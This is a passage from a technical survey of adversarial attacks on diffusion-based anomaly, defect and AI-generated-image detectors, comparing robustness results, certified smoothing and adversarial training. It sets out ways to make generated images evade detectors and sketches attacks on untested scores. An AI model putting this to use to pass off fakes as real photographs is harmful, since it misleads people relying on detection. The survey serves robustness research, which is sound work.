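A seemingly simpler defence is to purify the image before passing it to an existing detector. Cao and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of CFA, a detector that compares an image's features with those of flawless products. Without an attack, CFA had the best AUROC on MVTec AD, 0.992, but under PGD its AUROC was only 0.002. The table shows CFA's results with DiffPure at different noise levels, measured in steps out of a maximum of 1,000.

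| Noise steps in DiffPure | No attack | PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 |
| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 |

With little noise, the perturbation survives and fools CFA. With more noise, the purifier also removes the scratch or stain, so the product looks flawless to CFA. No noise level in the table removes the perturbation while keeping the defect. A classifier avoids this problem because a purified picture of a horse still shows a horse.

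AdvRAD also repairs the defect, but it then compares the repaired image with the original. Removing the defect produces the high score, so the denoiser doesn't have to separate the defect from the perturbation. AdvRAD did better on average than purification in all three collections, though purification did better on some products. On cables, DiffPure with 300 steps had a robust AUROC of 0.634, compared with AdvRAD's 0.389.

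### Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images also use reconstruction error, but they flag images with low error as fake, because a generative model usually reproduces its own images more accurately than camera photographs. Generated images therefore correspond to ID data and real photographs to OOD data. An attacker who wants a fake to pass as real has to raise its error.

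Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three of these detectors:

- DIRE moves an image along the probability-flow ODE to pure noise and back, then gives the pixel differences to a trained classifier.
- LaRE² works on the compressed code that latent diffusion models use in place of pixels. It adds noise to the code, measures the denoiser's error in predicting that noise, and uses a trained classifier on the result.
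- AEROBLADE has no diffusion step. It passes the image through a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, which compresses and decompresses it, and applies a threshold to the LPIPS distance between the input and the output.

Jiang and colleagues tested each detector on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per test. They ran 100 steps of a version of PGD that adapts its step size, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and gradients taken through the whole detector. For DIRE, they used the adjoint method to compute gradients through the long ODE path. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% in every case, so the attack made the detectors misclassify both real and generated images.

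Attacks with smaller perturbation budgets often succeeded too. At 1/255, AEROBLADE classified only about 20% of the images correctly after 100 attack steps. DIRE's accuracy collapsed almost as soon as the attack began. At low budgets, LaRE²'s accuracy held up for a while on images from two of the generators, then fell close to 0% as the attack continued.

The attacker did not need to know which detector was in use. Perturbations made for one detector and one generator reduced the accuracy of other detectors, trained on other generators, to about 50%. This happened because the detectors tended to give every image the same answer, which is right half the time on a balanced test. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy less. On images from FLUX, a recent generator, DIRE still had an accuracy of about 85% and LaRE² about 75%.

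Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked AEROBLADE and two newer autoencoder methods, HFI and RDD. None of the three uses a trained classifier. HFI subtracts the reconstruction distance of a blurred copy to reduce the influence of the background, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy.

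The attacks changed only the generated images, using 20 steps. One pushed the image's compressed code as far as possible from its original value. The other directly increased the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction, and was usually stronger. On 300 generated and 100 real images, the AUROCs of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below at perturbation sizes of 3/255 or 4/255. The attack still worked when it targeted one autoencoder and the detector used others, and neither JPEG compression nor blur restored reliable detection.

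These perturbations may be visible. At 3/255, Demchenko and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance from the original of about 0.24 for the attack on the code and 0.38 for the attack on the reconstruction. Both are far above the 0.05 limit in Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack. However, structural similarity was about 0.96 out of 1, which suggests a much smaller change.

Detectors that rely on trained classifiers do no better under attack. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven such detectors of generated images by changing both real and generated images. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the AUROCs fell to between 0.00 and 0.05. The reconstruction detectors' failure therefore shows that reconstruction did not add protection, but gives no reason to think it made them more vulnerable.

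Purification failed here too, with accuracy staying near 50% in most settings when Jiang and colleagues purified the attacked images with the model that had generated them. Purifying unattacked images reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. The purifier erased the small differences in reconstruction that these detectors rely on, much as purification erased the scratches that CFA was meant to detect.

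### A study in which reconstruction helped

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about DIRE. They trained detectors to separate real faces from generated ones, then attacked the detectors with PGD. Two ordinary image classifiers fell to 0% accuracy on all five test datasets. A classifier trained on DIRE's error maps had between 38.9% and 99.7% accuracy, even though it had seen no attacked images in training. When it was trained on attacked images, its accuracy was at least 99.9% on every dataset. But when Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE's classifier against attacks, its robust accuracy was 0% for three generators and 3.4% for the fourth.

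The attacks were very different. In the algorithm that Sun and colleagues print, PGD feeds the image directly to the classifier to compute the gradient of its loss. The DDIM reconstruction, a fast deterministic version of the path to noise and back, runs only after the perturbation is finished. If their test attack worked the same way, it didn't account for how pixel changes affect the reconstruction, and was closer to a transfer attack than a white-box one. Their main text also gives no perturbation budget. Jiang and colleagues' attack differentiated through the reconstruction. They trained their classifier by perturbing the error maps directly, which may have prepared it poorly for perturbed pixels.

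Part of the remaining accuracy may have come from a bias towards calling images fake. Each of Sun and colleagues' datasets contains only real or only generated faces, so a detector that calls everything fake has an accuracy of 100% on the generated ones. After training on one real and one generated dataset, the DIRE classifier correctly classified 100% and 78.7% of attacked images in the two generated sets, but 65.5%, 7.3% and 0.8% in the three real sets. Its accuracy on the last of these was 91.8% before the attack. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar one-sided failure under transferred attacks.

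Attacks that ignore the reconstruction can even make detection easier. In *DiffDefense*, Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo (2023) used attacks designed only to fool classifiers of handwritten characters. They then searched for starting noise that would make a diffusion model reproduce each attacked image. The model reproduced attacked images less accurately than clean ones, and the reconstruction error separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for five of seven attacks.

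RDD's optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model's denoiser handles the compressed code, behaved similarly. Demchenko and colleagues tested it on Midjourney images. It performed near chance without an attack and improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack targeted the autoencoder and pushed the code away from those the denoiser handles well. An attacker who included the denoiser in the objective might remove this advantage, but Demchenko and colleagues did not test that.

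### What could explain the difference

The table compares the main results. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but accuracy far below 50% on a balanced test also implies a poor AUROC.

| Detector | Budget | Images attacked | Result under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD, MVTec AD | 2/255 | both classes | AUROC 0.811 | Cao and colleagues |
| AdvRAD, ViSA with EOT | 2/255 | both classes | AUROC 0.739 | Cao and colleagues |
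| AnoDDPM, one step | 2/255 | both classes | AUROC 0.353 | Cao and colleagues |
| AEROBLADE | 1/255 | both classes | accuracy about 20% | Jiang and colleagues |
| AEROBLADE, HFI, RDD | 3/255 to 4/255 | generated only | AUROC 0.5 or below | Demchenko and colleagues |
| DIRE, LaRE², AEROBLADE | 8/255 | both classes | accuracy near 0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| DIRE, faces | not stated | both classes | accuracy 39% to 99.7% | Sun and colleagues |

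The larger budget in most attacks on generated-image detectors explains only part of the gap. AEROBLADE's accuracy was about 20% at half of AdvRAD's budget. With equal numbers of real and generated images, its true positive rate was therefore about 60 percentage points below its false positive rate, and its AUROC could not have been above about 0.40. Demchenko and colleagues' budget is also closer to AdvRAD's than it looks, because they attacked only one class. Attacking both classes roughly doubles the shift between them, so 4/255 on one class is comparable to about 2/255 on both.

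Randomness cannot be the whole explanation either. LaRE² adds random noise and still failed at 8/255, although AdvRAD is random while DIRE and AEROBLADE are deterministic, which fits the idea that randomness protects. When Cao and colleagues averaged gradients to counter AdvRAD's randomness, its AUROC on ViSA fell by 0.074, a small share of its lead over the other detectors.

DIRE and LaRE² both use a trained classifier, which gives the attacker another target. AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD have no trained classifier and still failed under attack, but all three measure distance with LPIPS, which is a neural network. AdvRAD uses squared pixel differences and has no network after the denoiser.

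It also matters whether the attacker needs to raise or lower the reconstruction error. Jiang and colleagues note that a reconstruction distance cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so an attacker has more room to raise the error of a fake than to lower the error of a real photograph. Evading a generated-image detector means raising the error, which can be as simple as adding detail that the model can't reproduce, whereas evading an OOD detector means lowering it. The attack of Demchenko and colleagues is therefore more like one that causes false alarms in OOD detection than one that hides OOD inputs. Lowering the error is still possible, since AEROBLADE's near-zero accuracy at 8/255 includes real photographs whose error the attacker had to reduce.

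The size of the error before the attack probably matters more. Suppose a scratch differs from its restoration by 40 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 2 steps, but cannot influence the restoration, can reduce the difference only to 38. The squared error then falls from 1,600 to 1,444, or about 10%. If the difference is only 2 steps, the same change can remove the squared error or quadruple it.

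Defects often leave large differences, whereas the differences between real and generated images are subtle. DIRE is an extreme case because, like Le Bellier and Audebert's ODEED score, it measures only the solver's numerical errors. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the attack changed each detector's error map φ(x):

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the change was almost as large as the original error map. LaRE² had a lower ρ and gained more from training on attacked images. After that training, its robust accuracy was 90.3% on FLUX images, where ρ was small, and between 23.1% and 38.5% on images from the other three generators.

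AnoDDPM shows that large errors are not enough to resist attack. It was tested on the same defects in the same photographs as AdvRAD and still failed at 2/255. LaRE² adds Gaussian noise but relies on small errors, and it also failed. A reconstruction detector may therefore need both large errors and noise that disrupts the perturbation. This is an inference, because the detectors differ in many other ways and no experiment has varied one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed.

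Attack strength remains a competing explanation. AutoAttack lowered AdvRAD's AUROC by 0.213 in the four categories where researchers compared it with PGD, and nobody has run Jiang and colleagues' 100-step attack on AdvRAD. AdvRAD may therefore be less robust than it looks, and for now 0.811 is best read as an upper limit at 2/255 on product photographs.

### Scores that nobody has attacked

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a white-box attack on DDPM-OOD, LMD, Projection Regret, DiffPath, EigenScore or DUO. DUO is only a few weeks old, but DDPM-OOD dates from 2022. The published results for all six are for unattacked images. The limitations that *Projection Regret* (2023) discusses, for example, concern the consistency model's image quality at high resolution.

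The computation an attack requires explains some of this gap but not all of it. The table estimates how long the forward passes of a 200-step attack would take, with one run of the detector per step, using the scoring times that Javid and colleagues measured on a data-centre graphics card. Backward passes would add to this time, and averaging over more noise draws would multiply it.

| Score | Time to score one image | 200 attack steps, forward passes only | Closest relative that researchers have attacked |
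|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 3.6 seconds | 12 minutes | AdvRAD, and AEROBLADE for LPIPS |
| LMD | 191 seconds | 10.6 hours | none |
| Projection Regret | – | – | HFI |
| DiffPath | about 0.28 seconds | about 1 minute | DIRE |
| EigenScore | 9.5 seconds | 32 minutes | none |
| DUO | 0.28 seconds | about 1 minute | AdvRAD, for its pixel error |

DiffPath would be the easiest to attack because its path to noise is deterministic and short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Jiang and colleagues have already computed gradients through DIRE, which uses the same kind of path.

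DiffPath could appear robust to PGD because of gradient masking. Heng and colleagues compute the final score from a smoothed histogram that is almost flat far from the ID data, so its gradient there is close to zero and PGD would barely change the image. An attacker can avoid this by ignoring the histogram and moving the path statistic itself towards its average on ID images. In the version that uses only curvature, the attacker has to change just one number per image. An image of a house number would pass as ID once its curvature was typical of photographs, even if its path was otherwise unusual.

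EigenScore looks expensive because it searches repeatedly for the directions in which the denoiser's estimate is most uncertain. An attacker does not have to differentiate through that search. For a symmetric matrix A with an eigenvalue λ that no other direction shares, and a matching eigenvector v of unit length, a small change dA in the matrix changes the eigenvalue by

dλ = vᵀ (dA) v

The change in v has no first-order effect, so the attacker can run the search normally, hold the resulting directions fixed, and backpropagate only through the last pair of network evaluations for each direction. The gradient would be approximate because a trained denoiser's derivative is only approximately symmetric. The same shortcut applies to DUO's sensitivity score, where the matrix R Rᵀ is exactly symmetric.

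To hide an OOD image from the score of Shoushtari and colleagues, an attacker has to find a nearby image about which the denoiser is more certain. None of the attacks in this section targeted a denoiser's uncertainty, so it is unclear whether a perturbation of 8/255 is enough.

DDPM-OOD's partial noising resembles AdvRAD's, and averaging over many noise levels might make its score harder to attack. But nearly all of its success on house numbers comes from LPIPS, and every attacked detector in this section that used LPIPS failed. An attacker might also concentrate on the noise levels that respond most strongly, because the score is a plain average of 200 standardised distances and a large drop in a few can offset the rest. Projection Regret subtracts a second reconstruction distance to cancel the background, and HFI does something similar with a blurred copy. That subtraction made HFI somewhat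 more robust than AEROBLADE, but its AUROC still fell to 0.5 or below by 4/255.

LMD differs from all of these because its diffusion model never receives the hidden pixels. An attacker can move those pixels towards the model's reconstruction by at most ε, and can change the visible pixels to steer the reconstruction towards the hidden content. Changing the visible pixels is probably the stronger method, but computing its gradient means differentiating through the whole inpainting process, which requires the most computation of any in the table.

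A first test would have to use ID sets on which the scores work without an attack. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) measured AUROCs between 0.454 and 0.630 for DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. At that scale the scores are already close to chance, so there would be little detection ability left for an attack to remove.

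## Can a diffusion-based detector be made reliably robust?

No one has yet made a diffusion-based detector reliably robust at the perturbation budgets attackers normally use. Randomised smoothing can guarantee that a detector's decision will not change, but so far only for perturbations much smaller than those in the attacks above. Adversarial training gives better results at large budgets, but the leading detectors that use it do not run a diffusion model when they score an image.

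### A guarantee from added noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the answer, which no number of failed attacks can provide. Randomised smoothing provides one for any detector:

1. Choose a threshold h for the OOD score and a noise strength σ.
2. Make many noisy copies of the input, say 10,000, by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
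3. Score each copy and find the share p of copies whose score is above h.
4. If p is above one half, call the input OOD.

This majority vote stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The length here is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. If most copies score below h, the same formula protects the answer "ID", with p as the share below.

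The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker shifts the input by a length r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most lies on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is still above one half as long as r is less than R. The argument does not depend on how the detector works internally. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the theorem, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, for "any deterministic or random function", so it also covers detectors that add random noise of their own.

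Suppose σ = 0.125 and 8,500 of 10,000 copies score above the threshold. The true share could be slightly below 0.85, so the operator uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, about 0.839. Since Φ⁻¹(0.839) is 0.99, the radius is 0.125 × 0.99 ≈ 0.124. If all 10,000 copies scored above the threshold, the lower limit would be 0.9993 and the radius 0.40, or about 3.2σ, which is the largest radius possible with that many copies.

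These radii are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change about 650 of the 196,608 values in a 256×256 image by one step on the 0–255 scale. An attack that changes every value by 2/255 has a length of about 3.5. To certify an image against it with 10,000 noisy copies, the standard deviation of the noise, σ, would have to be at least 1.09, which is larger than the whole pixel range.

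### AdvRAD's certificate

Cao and colleagues smoothed AdvRAD, the factory-defect detector that kept an average AUROC of 0.811 under PGD. For four of the 15 MVTec AD categories, they report a certified AUROC, intended as a lower bound on AUROC under any perturbation up to a given length. The table shows their results at two noise strengths.

| Category | σ = 0.125, radius 0 | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
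|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.665 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
| Grids | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrushes | 1.000 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Wood | 0.983 | 0.848 | 0.960 | 0.792 | 0.667 |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but can hide the defect. Doubling σ to 0.25 lowered the AUROC for bottles from 0.999 to 0.665 before any attack, and the certified AUROC at radius 0.1 from 0.920 to 0.288. The scores for toothbrushes and grids barely fell. The detector had done well on all four categories under PGD, so we can infer little from these results about categories where it is weak, such as pills and cables.

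Reconstruction scores make this trade-off worse. AdvRAD already adds noise to an image before restoring it, but that noise can't be used for the certificate, because the score also compares the restoration with the noise-free original. Smoothing therefore has to add a second layer of noise to the original. At σ = 0.25, this layer has a standard deviation of about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with 43 for the detector's own noise. The error map then contains leftover noise as well as the scratch.

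At σ = 0.125, every category has a certified AUROC of 0 at radius 0.2, probably because the detector used too few noisy copies. With 100 copies that all agree, the 99.9% lower limit on p is 0.933, which caps the radius at 1.5σ, or 0.188. The same cap explains the certified AUROC of 0 in all four categories at radius 0.1 when σ is 0.0625. Cao and colleagues do not state how many copies they used, but these results fit about 100. With 10,000 copies, the detector might have had a useful certificate at radius 0.2.

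### A mean that the vote does not protect

The theorem behind these figures has an error. It derives the radius from the share of noisy copies that score above the threshold but states the guarantee for their mean score, which that share does not determine.

Suppose the threshold is 1, and a product's score is 1.1 on 60% of its noisy copies and 0 on the rest. The majority lies above the threshold, so with σ = 0.125 the theorem implies that the mean stays above 1 for all perturbations shorter than 0.125 × Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.032. But the mean is 0.66, which is below the threshold even without an attack. The example uses only nonnegative scores because AdvRAD's score is the largest absolute value in an error map. The opposite error can happen too. If the score is 0.9 on 60% of the copies and 2 on the rest, the majority lies below the threshold while the mean is 1.34. Cao and colleagues don't prove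 the theorem in the paper or its appendix.

Using the median instead of the mean fixes this, because the median is above the threshold exactly when most copies are. The worst-case argument also bounds the new median after any perturbation shorter than r, keeping it between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores. With r = 0.1 and σ = 0.125, these are the 21st and 79th percentiles. An operator could then compute a valid certified AUROC as the chance that a random defective product's 21st-percentile score is higher than a random flawless product's 79th-percentile score.

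The published figures are based on predictions from the mean score and radii from the vote, so they are valid only where the mean and the median fall on the same side of the threshold. They probably do for most images, because the scores of noisy copies of one image should be close together. The paper does not report how often they fall on different sides.

The median version would work for any score in this report, including DDPM-OOD, DiffPath and DUO. Computing time is the main obstacle, as it is for smoothing in general (*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). Scoring 10,000 noisy copies of one image sequentially would take about 47 minutes with DUO and ten hours with DDPM-OOD. The detector would also need new thresholds, computed on noisy ID images, because likelihood scores detect pixel noise so reliably that they would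 otherwise flag nearly every copy as OOD.

### Denoising before a classifier

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents DISTRO, a detector that flags an image as OOD when a classifier has low confidence in all its categories. DISTRO classifies noisy copies of the image. Because classifiers do badly on noisy images, it first passes each copy through one step of a diffusion denoiser. It picks the noise level t at which β_t/α_t equals σ, the standard deviation of the added noise, so that the amount of noise matches what the denoiser was trained to remove. DISTRO doesn't compare the restored image with the original, so it avoids AdvRAD's second layer of noise.

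DISTRO also has a separate small network, the discriminator, that estimates the probability d that an image is in-distribution. With K categories, the final confidence in a category is

c · d + (1 − d) / K

where c is the classifier's own confidence. Even if an attacker drives c to 1, the final confidence can't exceed d + (1 − d)/K. For ten categories and d = 0.2, that is 0.28. Franco and colleagues use a discriminator whose training allows a computer to calculate the highest d an attacker can reach within an l-infinity budget.

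The next table gives AUROCs averaged over eight OOD sets, two of which are pure random noise. ProoD is the same detector without the diffusion denoiser. The attack changes only OOD images, by at most 0.01 per pixel value (about 2.5/255).

| ID set and detector | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed, l-infinity | Reported as guaranteed, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ProoD | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.524 |
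| CIFAR-10, DISTRO | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | 0.909 | 0.438 | 0.377 | 0.428 |
| CIFAR-100, DISTRO | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.375 | 0.594 |

The l-infinity guarantee comes entirely from the discriminator, not the diffusion model. The denoiser did raise the score under attack from 0.642 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10. However, stronger attacks later undid much of the robustness that researchers had credited to diffusion purifiers, so 0.832 is best read as an upper limit. ACET, an older detector that learns from attacked outliers and has no diffusion model, scored 0.930 in the same test, though its classifier was about four percentage points less accurate on normal images.

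The l2 column looks like the best certificate for a diffusion-based detector, but it does not describe attacked images. Franco and colleagues prove that if the smoothed classifier's highest confidence p is above one half, then it stays below

p + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p)

for all perturbations shorter than σ Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is valid but weak. At p = 0.7 it is 1.12, and a confidence can never exceed 1 anyway. The formula says nothing useful once p passes about 0.66.

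They then use this limit as the score of every ID and OOD image, and give a score of 0 to any image with p of one half or less. A lower limit is a fair worst case for ID images, because an attacker would lower their confidence. But an OOD image with a score of 0 counts as safely detected, even though an attacker could raise its confidence. Because the formula rises steadily with p, it also ranks images in the same order as p, except that the low-confidence images are tied at zero. The 0.890 is therefore the AUROC of the smoothed classifier on unattacked images, with those ties. It shows that the denoiser helps the classifier cope with random noise, which is a real but much smaller achievement.

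### Training on attacked outliers

Adversarial training is harder for detectors than for classifiers because there are no OOD images to attack during training. When Cao and colleagues trained the defect detector CFA on attacked images of flawless products alone, its AUROC under a 2/255 attack on BTAD was 0.264, compared with 0.878 for AdvRAD. Most robust detectors therefore add a substitute for OOD data.

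RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, generates its own outliers with a diffusion model. It first finds words close in meaning to the ID category, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds phrases such as "broken screw". It then takes an ID image, adds noise for 30% to 60% of the noising path, and denoises it while CLIP, a model that matches images with text, steers the result towards the new word or phrase. A filter discards images that still resemble the original category. A classifier then trains on attacked ID images and outliers, with one extra category for the outliers. RODEO doesn't use the diffusion model after training, so an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients through it.

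RODEO's generated outliers matter more on some data than others. With a single CIFAR-10 category as the ID set, RODEO had an AUROC of 0.702 under attack. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs as outliers instead gave 0.693, and Gaussian noise gave 0.152. With a single handwritten digit as the ID set, RODEO's outliers gave 0.946 and ImageNet photographs gave 0.428. Outliers seem to help most when they lie close to the ID data.

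*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) introduces AROS, which trains on artificial OOD features instead of outlier images. It first trains a classifier on attacked ID images and fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each category. Low-density points from these Gaussians serve as the OOD features. Another layer then moves each feature vector along a differential equation, and its training loss encourages both ID and OOD features to settle at stable points. A small displacement of a feature vector should therefore shrink as the vector moves. A final layer keeps the ID and OOD stable points apart.

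The PGD attack targeted the OOD score, using 1,000 steps, ten random starting points and a budget of 8/255 on both ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, AROS had an AUROC of 0.930 without an attack and 0.864 under PGD. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.882 without an attack, 0.801 under PGD, 0.789 under AutoAttack and 0.764 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. RODEO scored 0.382 and 0.378 on these pairs under PGD. The RODEO paper reports 0.695 for CIFAR-10, but that is an average over nine OOD sets, including easy ones such as handwritten digits.

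AROS may be less robust than these results suggest. The stability theorem guarantees that a small enough displacement will shrink, but it does not specify how small, or how far a pixel change of 8/255 moves the features. AROS also takes its stability condition from SODEF, a classifier defence that lost its robustness when Lee and Kim replaced adjoint gradients with direct ones. In the AROS paper's tests, standard classifiers with ordinary OOD scores had AUROCs of at most 0.043 under PGD. Adding the stabilising layer to a standard classifier, with no training on attacked images, raised the result on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 to 0.567. A layer that comes after the features can't easily undo damage to them, so some of this gain may come from gradient masking. The small drop under AutoAttack counts against this, since one of its four attacks uses no gradients. An independent test with direct gradients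 through every step of the equation would help settle the question.

### An attack that missed the detector

The highest figures come from sharpness-aware geometric defence (SaGD), but they are the least informative. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) trains a network on attacked images, using an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. The OOD score is the distance to nearby training features. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and six OOD sets, the average AUROC was 0.958 without an attack, 0.947 under ten PGD steps at 8/255 and 0.930 under AutoAttack.

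With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, however, the AUROC rose from 0.873 without an attack to 0.881 under PGD. An effective attack on the OOD score would have lowered it. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers, and the paper does not mention adapting them to the OOD score. Undefended detectors also did surprisingly well against them. One based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from each category's average, kept an AUROC of 0.736. When the attack targeted the score, Mirzaei and Mathis measured 0.043 for the same kind of detector on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.006 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. SaGD may still be robust, but its AUROC under an attack on its own score is unknown.

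### Why the figures do not form a ranking

All the attacks in the next table change both ID and OOD images.

| Detector | Data | Budget | PGD steps | No attack | Under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD | MVTec AD | 2/255 | not compared | 0.939 | 0.811 | Cao and colleagues |
| RODEO | MVTec AD | 2/255 | 1,000 | 0.615 | 0.149 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
| RODEO | CIFAR-10 vs nine sets | 8/255 | 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.695 | Mirzaei and colleagues |
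| RODEO | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 8/255 | 1,000 | 0.830 | 0.382 | Mirzaei and Mathis |
| AROS | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 8/255 | 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.864 | Mirzaei and Mathis |
| SaGD | CIFAR-10 vs six sets | 8/255 | 10 | 0.958 | 0.947 | Li and colleagues |

AROS's 0.864 does not show that it is more robust than AdvRAD. In its test, AROS has to tell small pictures of house numbers from small pictures of objects, while AdvRAD has to detect whether a large photograph of a bottle contains a crack. The attacks and their budgets also differ, and only AdvRAD adds random noise. For training, AROS needs category labels, RODEO needs category names and CLIP, and AdvRAD needs only photographs of flawless products.

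The first two rows test RODEO and AdvRAD on the same dataset with the same attack budget. AdvRAD does much better, but RODEO barely detected the defects even without an attack, so the comparison mostly shows that RODEO's generated outliers are a poor substitute for scratches.

Newer defect detectors offer a better comparison. *PatchGuard* (2025) trains a vision transformer on attacked images with artificial defects. On MVTec AD, it reports an AUROC of 0.711 under 1,000 PGD steps and 0.708 under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports 0.977 without an attack and 0.762 under 20 PGD steps at 8/255. In the same tests, PatchGuard scored 0.683, lower than in its own paper despite the weaker attack, so differences in set-up can matter as much as differences between methods. Neither detector uses a diffusion model to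 score images. AdvRAD's published results stop at 2/255, so the evidence at larger budgets is now stronger for these two detectors.
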